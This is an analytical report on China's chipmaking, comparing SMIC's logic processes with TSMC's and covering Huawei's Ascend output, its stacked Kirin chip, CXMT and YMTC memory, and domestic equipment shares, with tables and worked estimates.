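SMIC gets its finest lines from the side-wall method, which turns each printed line into two. To make the transistor fins, it apparently prints lines 128 nm apart, which an immersion machine can easily do, and doubles them twice, narrowing the spacing to 64 nm and then 32 nm. The lowest layer of wires, 32.5 nm apart, also needs two doublings. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, need only one. TSMC spaces the corresponding wires at least 40 nm apart and never needs a second doubling.

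The rest comes from the layout. Designers assemble a processor from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that sit in rows of equal height. SMIC has made these cells smaller. Each transistor has two fins, compared with three or four in early fin-based processes. The contact that controls a transistor lands directly on top of it instead of beside it, a feature N6 lacks. Neighbouring cells have one gate's width of insulation between them instead of two.

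| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Gate spacing | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Wire spacing, lowest layer | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Wire spacing, second layer | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | About 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The densities for N+3 and N6 are Ahmad and Wagner's, for a standard mix of two common cells. If the cells are otherwise alike, density is inversely proportional to cell height times gate spacing, so

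N+3 density ÷ N6 density = (240 × 57) ÷ (228 × 57) ≈ 1.05

SMIC's 5% advantage therefore comes entirely from cells that are 12 nm shorter. The same calculation gives the figure of 93 million for N+2.

Parts of SMIC's chip are well made. Its fins are 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6, and a tall, narrow fin gives the gate better control of the current. Ahmad and Wagner measured only a few cuts, but the difference was consistent. The lowest wires look worse. Their trenches narrow visibly towards the bottom, partly because the wires are so close together.

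### 5 nm-class or 7 nm-class

SMIC has published no node name for N+3, so analysts choose their own, and the choice depends on which dimension they look at.

SMIC's process is about 18% less dense overall than TSMC's 5 nm process, and its gates are 57 nm apart, compared with 48 nm in the industry roadmap for the 5 nm node. The case for calling it "5 nm-class" rests on its finest wires. Their 32.5 nm spacing is tighter than the 36 nm in both the roadmap for 5 nm and the processors Intel now sells on 18A, nominally a 1.8 nm process. But these wires only connect transistors inside a cell, and Ahmad and Wagner call the comparison with Intel cherry-picked.

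TechInsights calls N+3 a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology and found it "significantly less scaled" than 5 nm processes from TSMC and Samsung. It gives the exact densities only to subscribers. In 2026 it reconstructed the whole process, including the full set of masks, and its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* repeats the earlier finding. "7 nm-class" seems the better label, since N+3 matches N6, which TSMC counts as part of its 7 nm family. The labelling still matters for the output estimates below, some of which combine "5 nm and 7 nm".

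To truly match TSMC's 5 nm process, SMIC would have to use N+4, which is not yet in production. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that cells 198 nm high and gates 54 nm apart would bring SMIC to 138 million transistors per mm². More layers of wire would then probably need two doublings, and they expect the move to N+4 to be harder than the move to N+3. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, thinks Huawei will probably use N+4 for an AI chip due in late 2028. That would be eight years after TSMC's equivalent, although a phone chip made with N+4 may come sooner, as one did with N+3.

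### Speed and power

The Kirin 9030 Pro does worse on power than on density. Its fastest core draws 4.5 W. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster at integer arithmetic and draws 1 W, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. However, Apple uses a much newer TSMC process and has better core designs.

Apple's 5 nm M1, from 2020, is a fairer comparison. Its main core is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, largely because of its design, and the rest of the lead comes from a higher clock speed. Design and process are hard to separate, because a denser process leaves room for larger cores. The cleanest test would be to make the same core on SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6, but Huawei cannot order chips from TSMC.

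The graphics unit in Huawei's 9030 Pro is 70% faster than its predecessor in one standard test and slightly faster than that of a leading Qualcomm chip from 2022, but the best current phones are still about two and a half times as fast. Overall, Ahmad and Wagner rank the chip with Android flagships from three years earlier.

### Yield

SMIC publishes no yields for its advanced processes, and most estimates come from unnamed people in the industry. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* cites Financial Times sources who put yields at 5 nm and 7 nm below a third and SMIC's prices 40% to 50% above TSMC's. CSIS put the yield of fully working chips at 20%, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Tom's Hardware reports the same rate for AI chips from Cambricon, another SMIC customer, counting chips that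 work but miss their speed or voltage targets as failures. The insiders' estimate of 40% for advanced chips made on older machines is twice as high.

These yield figures conflict less than they seem to, because a larger die (a single piece of silicon) is more likely to contain a defect. A yield is therefore of little use for judging a process unless the die size is known. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, contains two dies of about 665 mm² each. If 20% of such dies work, the simple yield formula implies 0.24 defects per cm². At that defect rate, 38% of 400 mm² dies would work, as would about 70% of dies the size of the Kirin 9030 (140 mm²).

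Huawei seems to have designed around this problem. Its Ascend 950, which SMIC makes on N+3, has two dies of about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller size to raise the yield. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that low yields would keep N+3 from being viable for data-centre chips, but according to Epoch AI, one version of the 950 was already in mass production that quarter. TechInsights may still be right that SMIC can't make such chips profitably, even though Huawei is buying them.

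### Wafers per month

Estimates of capacity differ more than those of yield. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. They forecast 60,000 for 2026 and 80,000 for 2027, and call these numbers conservative. CSIS's industry sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 at 7 nm by the end of 2025. But a Nikkei Asia report from February 2026, relayed by the Russian technology site MForum.ru (2026), put the capacity of all of China at only 20,000.

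Part of the difference could come from comparing installed capacity with actual output, since a new line may take months to fill. CSIS's figure was also a target, which SMIC may have missed. The sources seem to disagree about the rest.

Nikkei Asia's sources also described plans to expand to 100,000 wafers a month within one or two years and 500,000 by 2030. Reaching 500,000 would mean a 25-fold increase in about four years. ASML counts 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip, so the extra 480,000 wafers would need about 16 million exposures a month. A scanner that exposes 330 wafers an hour and runs three-quarters of the time makes about 180,000 exposures a month, so China would need around 90 more scanners. N+3 probably takes more steps than ASML counted, which would raise that number. Unless China can keep importing scanners at that rate, the plan depends on domestic ones that are still being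 tested.

According to Ahmad and Wagner, the government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest foundry. Huawei is also building its own fabs. As of August 2026, however, SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm logic chips.

SMIC has plenty of demand. Its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, and its fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity. Most of that business is in older chips, but Chinese firms that cannot order AI chips from TSMC have to come to SMIC, even at higher prices. Export controls have thus given SMIC the captive customers that Rapidus lacks, and a chance to improve its manufacturing by making more chips.

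### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Ascend chips are the best-known use of SMIC's advanced capacity, but for years they were a poor measure of it because Huawei also had dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in breach of export controls. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs with two dies each, and they reject a much lower reported figure of 200,000. By their estimates, the chips for both years needed roughly two million dies, so the dies from TSMC could have covered them all.

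For 2026, three estimates are available:

| Source | Estimate for 2026 | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000 to 300,000 | 910C chips with Chinese-made HBM | Forecast of HBM supply, September 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | All Ascend chips, whatever their memory | Model of each source of memory |
| Bloomberg | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, including those in stock | People who know Huawei's plans |

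Epoch AI's estimate is almost twice as high as the Bloomberg figure in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The two numbers look almost identical, but Bloomberg's is in dies and Epoch AI's is in chips. The 910C and the 950 both have two compute dies, so 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate is also close to the 1.5 million chips that Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

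The much lower forecast by Patel and colleagues, however, agrees well with Epoch AI's, because only 240,000 of Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, 430,000 use foreign HBM from old stocks or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered the slower memory unsuitable for the leading models, but Huawei designed a version of the 950 to use it.

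Both groups conclude that memory limits Ascend output more than SMIC does. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 dies the size of the 910C's. At a 20% yield, even 20,000 wafers a month would produce almost four million good dies a year. That is more than any of these estimates requires, though phone chips and other customers also need wafers.

The chip count is also misleading because each chip is weak. Epoch AI calculates that the 1.5 million chips together have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship in 2026.

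### LogicFolding and "tau scaling"

Since SMIC cannot shrink transistors much further, Huawei has started stacking them. In May 2026 He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, presented what she calls the tau scaling law. Tau (τ) is the time a signal takes to travel through a circuit, and the law calls for shortening it by any available means instead of relying on smaller transistors. The label is very broad, and Huawei (2026) applies it to 381 of its chips from the past six years. Other companies call the same approach system-technology co-optimisation.

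The new technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) explains that workers align two wafers, press them together and heat them until the copper pads on each side fuse. The pads in the Kirin 9050 Pro are 1.5 µm apart, which gives about 50 million connections, compared with a spacing of about 10 µm in some of the most advanced stacked chips on the market. A signal that used to cross the chip along a wire can now pass directly to the other die. The paper reports that wires on the folded paths became 20% shorter in typical cores and up to 70% shorter in some critical places.

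Shorter wires save power because most of a chip's power goes into charging them. The standard formula is

P = α × C × V² × f

where α is the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle, C the capacitance (which grows with wire length), V the voltage and f the clock frequency. At the same performance as the 9030 Pro, He measured 66% less power in the AI unit, 58% less in the graphics unit and 41% less in the fastest processor core.

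Folding accounts for only part of the power saving. The AI unit now runs at 0.55 V instead of 0.85 V, which alone would cut its power by about 58%, since (0.55 ÷ 0.85)² is about 0.42. It can run at that voltage because it has four large cores working slowly, whereas the older chip had one large core and two small ones. The two dies together have about 70% more silicon than the Kirin 9030. A larger flat chip could have delivered part of this saving, though with longer wires.

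Huawei's density figure also needs careful reading. Huawei gives 238 million transistors per mm² for the new chip and 155 million for the old one, a gain of 55%. The old chip's figure is well above the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for N+3, so Huawei must be counting differently, perhaps by including densely packed memory. If the new chip's 238 million transistors sit on two layers, each layer averages 119 million per mm², less than the old chip's 155 million. Folding fits more transistors into the same area of the phone, but SMIC has to make more silicon for each chip.

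Teardowns confirm that the stacked chip exists. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes photographs by the analysts Kurnal Insights of two dies, each 120.65 mm². One holds most of the logic, reportedly on N+3, and the other holds the cache memory, on the older N+2. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, relays a second teardown, which found that each major block spans both dies, with the cache directly beneath the units that use it. This design is closer to the cache stacking AMD already sells than Huawei's description suggests, although Huawei's connections are much denser. Power and signals must also pass through the lower die, and the space around these connections takes up about 8% of its area.

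Independent speed tests are encouraging but limited. *Kirin возвращается в большую игру* (2026) reports that testers at GeekBay found the phone more efficient in one game than some rivals with recent Qualcomm chips. The comparison is uncertain because the phone was drawing the game at a modest resolution. The investment firm Bernstein thinks Huawei now trails Apple in phone chips by about three years, down from four. Huawei has put the chip only in its most expensive phones, perhaps because too few of the bonded pairs work.

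He says next year's chip already exists as test silicon, with connections 1 µm apart. Huawei plans to raise the speed of its fastest core from 3.1 GHz now to about 5 GHz by 2031, but most of the later chips exist only as designs or simulations. The first folded Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to ship its own stacked logic.

Huawei is targeting a density "equivalent to" a 1.4 nm process by 2031. TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4 nm chips in 2028, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Even if Huawei succeeds, it will be comparing the density of a stack of dies with that of a single layer. Ahmad and Wagner read its roadmap as reaching 295 million transistors per mm² in 2031. By the same count, a 2026 AMD chip already has 460 million. They also think Huawei's planned jump in 2031 would require a third layer, some use of EUV, or much finer patterning than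 SMIC has now.

### Skill and dependence

SMIC's record is strong evidence of process skill. Its yields are poor by TSMC's standards, but it produces complex processors year after year and has matched the density of TSMC's N6 process without the EUV machines that TSMC used. Some of that skill came from abroad, notably with Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017. Huawei's designers also had to work without the leading American chip-design software.

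SMIC still uses imported machines, although Huawei described the Kirin 9050 Pro as free of American technology. TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* points out that SMIC has ASML scanners in use, along with equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research that it acquired before October 2022. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread from manufacturing to AI* (Ma, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, reports that the chip designer MetaX has a processor in mass production on an "entirely domestic manufacturing process", but a Chinese fab that uses imported machines could fit that description.

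The imports continued after 2022. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment that year, more than half of it from American companies. They also described two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers. One was under restrictions because it made advanced chips, while the other could freely import machines for making older chips.

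These machines need spare parts and servicing for as long as they run. Patel and colleagues predicted that if the US government blocked the sale and servicing of every machine with any American content, China's existing advanced fabs would be severely handicapped, or even unusable, within six months. They were arguing for tighter controls, and nobody has tested the prediction.

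## Chinese memory chips: CXMT and YMTC

China's two main memory makers were both founded in 2016. YMTC, in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, which stores files in phones and solid-state drives. CXMT, in Hefei, makes DRAM. YMTC's newest chips are about as dense as any competitor's, while CXMT is several years behind in DRAM, and neither company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume.

### How the three kinds of memory differ

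A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second and loses its data when the power goes off. NAND flash traps the charge inside insulating material, where it can stay for years without power. HBM is a stack of 8 or 12 DRAM dies with vertical connections running through them, which let a processor read 1,024 bits at a time.

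NAND makers add storage capacity by stacking more layers of cells. The fab deposits hundreds of thin films, then etches holes through the whole stack, which is 7 to 10 µm thick. According to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*, the same lithography can be used for 128 layers or more than 300, if the etching machine can cut a clean hole to the bottom.

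DRAM cells still lie side by side, so fitting in more of them usually requires printing finer lines. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two Korean leaders, now use EUV for some layers. HBM can use an older DRAM process, but its dies are large, the manufacturer has to join them without cracking any, and one bad die can ruin a whole stack.

### YMTC up to 2022

YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then bonds the two wafers face to face. This method, which it calls Xtacking, saves the space the control circuits would take up beside the cells.

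YMTC's 64-layer chip went into production in 2019, about two years after Samsung's. James and Choe, of TechInsights, gave its density as 4.41 gigabits per mm², level with the equivalent chip from Micron and Intel and almost 30% above Samsung's.

In November 2022 TechInsights found a 232-layer YMTC chip in a solid-state drive from Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. TechInsights predicted that YMTC would lead the world in NAND technology before 2030, the South China Morning Post reported. Yole Group, a French research firm, put the chip's density at 15.47 gigabits per mm², compared with 10.9 for Samsung's 176-layer chip and 10.3 for Micron's. The comparison did not include the 232-layer chip Micron had announced that July. YMTC's lag behind its rivals had still shrunk from two years to a few months.

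### YMTC under export controls

US rules issued in October 2022 restricted equipment for making NAND with 128 layers or more, and the US added YMTC to the Entity List two months later. YMTC had expected restrictions. According to CSIS, the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time on replacing American technology from 2019, when no significant controls applied to it.

The controls still hurt, and CSIS believes they reversed some of China's progress in NAND. YMTC lost 19.2 billion yuan in 2023 on revenue of 18.7 billion, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmaker YMTC files for $4.6 billion STAR market IPO*. But a glut pushed other memory makers into losses that year too, so the controls cannot account for all of YMTC's loss.

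YMTC's next chip reached the market by early 2025. It has 294 layers, of which 267 store data, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost Comparison* lists competing chips with 321 layers (SK Hynix), 276 (Micron) and 236 (Samsung). heise online's *YMTC* called YMTC's chip the densest on sale at the time. Samsung licensed YMTC's bonding patents in February 2025, which suggests that the method is valuable. But most of the chips YMTC ships still have 160 or 232 layers.

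YMTC accounted for 14% of the world's NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, behind Samsung with 25% and SK Hynix with 22%, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND maker* (2026) reports that the company has told investors it wants to be the largest producer by the end of 2027. That looks very ambitious, because its two fabs already run at 98% of their capacity of about 200,000 wafers a month. A third fab will add 50,000 by 2027, but YMTC has earmarked roughly half of that fab's output for DRAM, so NAND wafer output would rise by only about an eighth. Newer chips hold more data per wafer, but probably not enough to nearly double YMTC's share. Its long-term target of about 20% of world supply is easier to believe.

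YMTC's third fab is also a test of domestic tools. Chinese officials now reject most new fabs that would buy less than half of their equipment in China, although no published regulation sets this threshold. Reuters' sources said in April 2026 that the third fab had passed it, and Wang (2026), in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*, reports a target of up to 70% for the company's next NAND factory. YMTC still imports its lithography machines, so even a fab with 70% Chinese tools would need foreign suppliers.

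### CXMT's inheritance from Qimonda

CXMT began as a project of the Hefei city government and Zhu Yiming, a chip entrepreneur who had worked in Silicon Valley. The city's investment companies paid 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces CXMT's first technology to Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT's leaders have said they obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. In December 2019 the company also licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents from the firm that had bought them.

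The most valuable item was a cell design called the buried wordline. In this design, the wire that switches a row of transistors sits in a trench, which reduces the area of a cell from 8F² to 6F², where F is the size of the smallest feature. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all use this design today. CXMT also hired engineers from Qimonda and Micron who knew how to turn such a design into a working process. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

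CXMT planned to start production in early 2019 but was about a year late, according to Shilov's *ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is Ramping up Chinese DRAM Using Qimonda IP* (2019). The company called its first process 19 nm, but TechInsights took the chip apart and measured 22 nm (*CXMT CXDQ3A8AM-CG 2x nm (22nm) 8 Gb DDR4 Advanced Memory Essentials*).

### Five generations of DRAM

CXMT calls its processes G1 to G5. The leading memory makers label their recent processes, from oldest to newest, 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. DDR4 and DDR5 are industry standards for computer memory, and LPDDR5X is a standard for phone memory.

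| CXMT chip | In production or on sale | Leaders' nearest equivalent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DDR4 chip (G1) | 2020 | Samsung's 20 nm, 2014 | About 6 years |
| DDR5 chip (G4) | Early 2025 | 1z, 2019 | More than 5 years |
| LPDDR5X chip (G5) | September 2026 | 1a, 2021, or 1b, 2023 | 3 to 6 years |

TechPowerUp gives a shorter delay of about three years for G4, but the leaders had 1z in production well before 2022. For G5, the delay depends on which of the leaders' processes it matches. Wang and colleagues equated G5 with 1a in June 2026, before CXMT had published G5's dimensions. In September, CXMT's vice-president Luo Xiaodong made the much stronger claim that the company was "on par with the most advanced mass-produced nodes", according to The Business Times' *China's CXMT says new memory chip platform enters mass production* (2026).

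CXMT gives the half-pitch in G5's memory array as 11.95 nm and says that a wafer holds at least 50% more dies than on G4. TechInsights measured 14.8 nm on G4. If the whole cell shrank in proportion, the density would rise by a factor of

(14.8 ÷ 11.95)² ≈ 1.53

so CXMT's two claims fit together. They also imply a bigger step than the one from G3 to G4, which made cells only 20% smaller. G5 may therefore turn out to be closer to 1b than to 1a, though hardly level with 1c, the leaders' newest. TechInsights had not yet analysed a G5 chip in November 2026, and the 50% figure includes faulty dies, so G5's yield is unknown.

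CXMT makes these lines by quadruple patterning, so its lithography machines print a half-pitch of 47.8 nm (4 × 11.95). The practical limit of immersion lithography is about 40 nm, so the lines could shrink to about 10 nm, perhaps one more generation. Standing the transistor upright would also save space, because it reduces a cell from 6F² to 4F², a third less area, without finer lines. CXMT's president has promised the first such product by the end of 2026. The company kept to its schedule for G5, at least. In early 2025, Li's *CXMT advances to 16nm DRAM production, pushes 15nm development* reported that this process would reach mass production in late 2026.

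### CXMT's output and its stock market listing

CXMT runs three fabs, each with a capacity of around 100,000 wafers a month. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 9.5% of the world's DRAM revenue, up from 7.6% a quarter earlier, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026). Samsung had 39.4%, SK Hynix 24.9% and Micron 23.3%.

CXMT makes more wafers than one would expect from its revenue. Wang and colleagues expect it to reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, not far below Micron's 385,000. But CXMT gets less memory out of each wafer, and they estimate that its cost per bit of DDR5 is more than 30% above the leaders'.

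CXMT loses heavily in an ordinary market. In 2023 its gross margin was −113%, meaning it spent more than two yuan making chips for every yuan of sales, and its prospectus gives its net loss that year as 16.3 billion yuan. Then demand from AI data centres caused a memory shortage. In the first quarter of 2026 CXMT shipped only 11% more memory than in the previous quarter, but its prices rose by about 57%. Its profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion), several times its total losses over the previous decade. A similar turn in the market helped Samsung in the late 1980s.

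CXMT listed on Shanghai's STAR Market on 27 July 2026. According to China Securities Journal (2026), it sold shares at 8.66 yuan each and raised about 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), almost twice the 29.5 billion yuan it had planned to invest. The shares rose 466% on the first day.

### High-bandwidth memory

In August 2024, *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report that CXMT was already making HBM in volume. That report seems to have been premature, since Wang and colleagues estimate that HBM took up only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025.

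CXMT has since sent samples of HBM3E, a more advanced type, to several Chinese designers of AI chips. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says CXMT planned to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

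For HBM3 with eight dies in a stack, Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the dies pass their tests and 70% of the stacks then survive assembly:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25

On these figures, CXMT loses more at the wafer stage than in stacking, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Taller stacks would lower the assembly yield. If every die adds the same risk, a 70% yield for eight dies becomes about 59% for twelve (0.7^1.5).

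CXMT plans to expand its HBM3E production in 2027, about three years after SK Hynix and Samsung began commercial production in 2024. If CXMT's HBM3E still performs like HBM3, which SK Hynix put into production in 2022, the gap is five years. People familiar with CXMT also put the gap at three to five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. The Korean firms have moved on to HBM4.

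The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, so Chinese AI chipmakers cannot easily buy it abroad. Smuggled HBM can cost several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other firms raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in 2026 as memory became more expensive. Huawei ships HBM of its own design but will not say who makes it.

The shortage is partly due to CXMT's commercial choice to make ordinary DRAM, which yields more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, at a better margin. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to change this, and forecast that CXMT will produce 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. If the yield also doubled from 25% to 50%, monthly output would rise almost fourfold. Memory could then stop being the tightest limit on Chinese AI processors by about 2028,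 but only if CXMT learns much faster than it has so far.

### Why memory has moved faster than logic

China's NAND is clearly fewer years behind the world leaders than its logic chips are, but its DRAM is not. SMIC's N+3 logic process came about five years after TSMC's equivalent, and CXMT is about as far behind in DRAM. Memory's lead over logic is much larger in quantity. CXMT has almost a tenth of the world's DRAM revenue and YMTC has a seventh of its NAND shipments, while SMIC makes few advanced chips compared with TSMC.

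Memory chips are standard products, which explains much of that. A phone maker can switch from Samsung's DRAM to CXMT's fairly easily, whereas a processor designer has to adapt a chip to each foundry's process. The Investor reports that CXMT announced mass production of LPDDR6, the newest standard for phones, before Samsung or SK Hynix did. During the shortage, CXMT has been able to charge only 5% to 10% less than its rivals. But a ready market does not create the skill needed to make HBM, which also follows a common standard and which Chinese buyers desperately want.

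Chipmaking tools explain the companies' technical results better than state funding does. YMTC and CXMT started in the same year with generous state backing, but YMTC, which depends less on lithography, got much closer to the leaders. CXMT's lag in HBM fits this explanation poorly, because HBM does not need the newest lithography. But CXMT began developing HBM3E only around 2024, so it has had little time to improve its yields.

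The timing of the controls also mattered. They reached SMIC in 2019 and 2020, but YMTC could buy American equipment until late 2022, when it already had its 232-layer chip. American toolmakers still had licences to supply CXMT with equipment for HBM in 2024. Both companies used the extra time to fill their fabs with foreign machines, but this cannot explain why YMTC went on to 294 layers after losing access to American equipment.

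CXMT may have less freedom to import equipment for its next expansion. It is building fabs in Shanghai and Hefei that need immersion machines, and the MATCH Act, in its original form, would stop it from importing any.

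## China's equipment targets and its tools other than lithography

SMIC, YMTC and CXMT built their advanced fabs around foreign machines. The Chinese government has been trying to replace such machines for more than 20 years, and has had the most success with those that etch, coat, polish and clean wafers. In 2025 Chinese toolmakers supplied roughly a quarter, by value, of the equipment that fabs in China bought, but almost none of the lithography machines.

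### Plans and funds

The 863 Program, launched in March 1986, funded research in fields the government considered strategic. In 2002 it started a project to build a lithography machine. The 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in chips also set up "mega projects". One, usually called the 02 Special Project, began in 2008 and funded chipmaking machines and processes.

Much more money followed from 2014, when the government created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), which buys shares in chip companies. Its first phase raised about 139 billion yuan, its second about 204 billion in 2019, and its third 344 billion ($47 billion) in 2024, as much as the first two together. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tighter controls, puts the total at about $100 billion and estimates that the industry received another $73 billion in direct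 state funding between 2014 and 2021. A larger fund began in late 2025. According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), it may raise up to 1 trillion yuan for chips, AI and similar fields, and can wait 15 to 20 years for a return.

The government also pushes chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment. It has an unwritten rule that half of a new fab's equipment should be Chinese, and VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn* reports subsidies of up to 15% for fabs that buy domestic tools.

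### The 2015 targets and their outcomes

In September 2015 a state advisory committee published a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's plan to replace imports in key industries. CSIS lists its targets for chipmaking equipment:

| Target | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the process equipment for 90 to 32 nm is domestic | Before 2020 | Missed |
| Half of the 90 nm lithography machines are domestic | Before 2020 | Missed |
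| 30% of the process equipment for 20 to 14 nm is domestic | Before 2025 | Almost certainly missed |
| China makes its own immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 | Missed (small numbers reported in July 2026) |
| China makes its own EUV machines | Before 2030 | Pending (prototype only) |

The verdicts on process equipment are inferences, because domestic shares by node are not public. The House committee estimates that Chinese firms supplied 6% of their home equipment market in 2020. Even if all their sales had been tools for 90 to 32 nm, they could have supplied half of such tools only if these made up 12% of the market or less. For 20 to 14 nm, the evidence is a CSIS finding from late 2024 that fabs used Chinese equipment almost exclusively for older chips. In September 2024 Bernstein likewise thought China might miss the roadmap's targets for equipment and materials, though it would probably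 beat those for designing and making chips.

Officials also set a target of 30% domestic equipment for 2025. The China Semiconductor Industry Association announced that the share reached 35%, up from 25% in 2024, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Whether China met the target depends on how one counts the domestic share.

### Why the domestic shares conflict

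| Year | Chinese share of equipment | Source | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.6% | CSIS | Value of purchases by all customers operating in China |
| 2023 | 14% | House committee | Value, in a narrower market |
| 2023 | 15% | Bernstein | Value, in a narrower market |
| 2025 | 23% | Yole Group | Value of the year's purchases |
| 2025 | 35% | Industry association | Number of machines |

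CSIS left open which of the 2023 figures was right. It agrees with the House committee, however, that Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of world sales that year. If they sold almost everything at home, then

share of home market = 3.2% ÷ China's share of world purchases

China bought about a third of the world's chipmaking equipment, which puts Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market at 9.6%. For that share to be 14%, China would have to have bought only 23% of the world's equipment. The higher estimates may therefore leave out some buyers in China, perhaps foreign-owned fabs such as Samsung's.

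The 2025 figures are easier to reconcile. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, reports both from the same Chinese analysts: domestic tools took 23% of the money that fabs spent on equipment that year, but made up 35% of the machines. Chinese machines are cheaper, and fabs still import the most expensive kinds. If both figures cover the same machines, the average imported one costs

(0.77 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.23 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.8

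times as much as the average Chinese one.

The 35% is reported as a share of all the machines in Chinese fabs, but it more likely covers only those installed in 2025. Fabs keep machines for many years, so the share of all machines should change slowly, yet the reported figure rose by ten points in one year. If the machines added in 2025 made up a fifth of the total, three-quarters of them would have had to be Chinese to produce that rise.

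The 35% can't be a share of spending either, although some reports present it that way. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) cites the accounting firm Deloitte for a 35% share of a $55.9 billion market, which would be almost $20 billion. But four of the main Chinese suppliers, Naura, AMEC, Piotech and ACM Research, together sold only $8 billion to $9 billion of equipment in 2025, according to the company accounts in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. A 23% share, or about $13 billion, is far more plausible. By value, then, China fell short of 30%, though its share still grew fast from 2021, when Yole Group puts it at only 8%.

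### Progress by type of tool

*Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) gives Chinese firms' share of world sales for each type of machine. The earlier figures come from a 2025 analysis by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Dohmen and Feldgoise work.

| Type of tool | Main Chinese suppliers | Earlier share | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
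| Polishing | Hwatsing | 1.5% (2022) | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | AMEC, Naura, ACM Research | Under 3% (2019) | 10.2% |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | 2% (2019) | 9.8% |
| Lithography | SMEE | Near zero (2019) | 0.2% |

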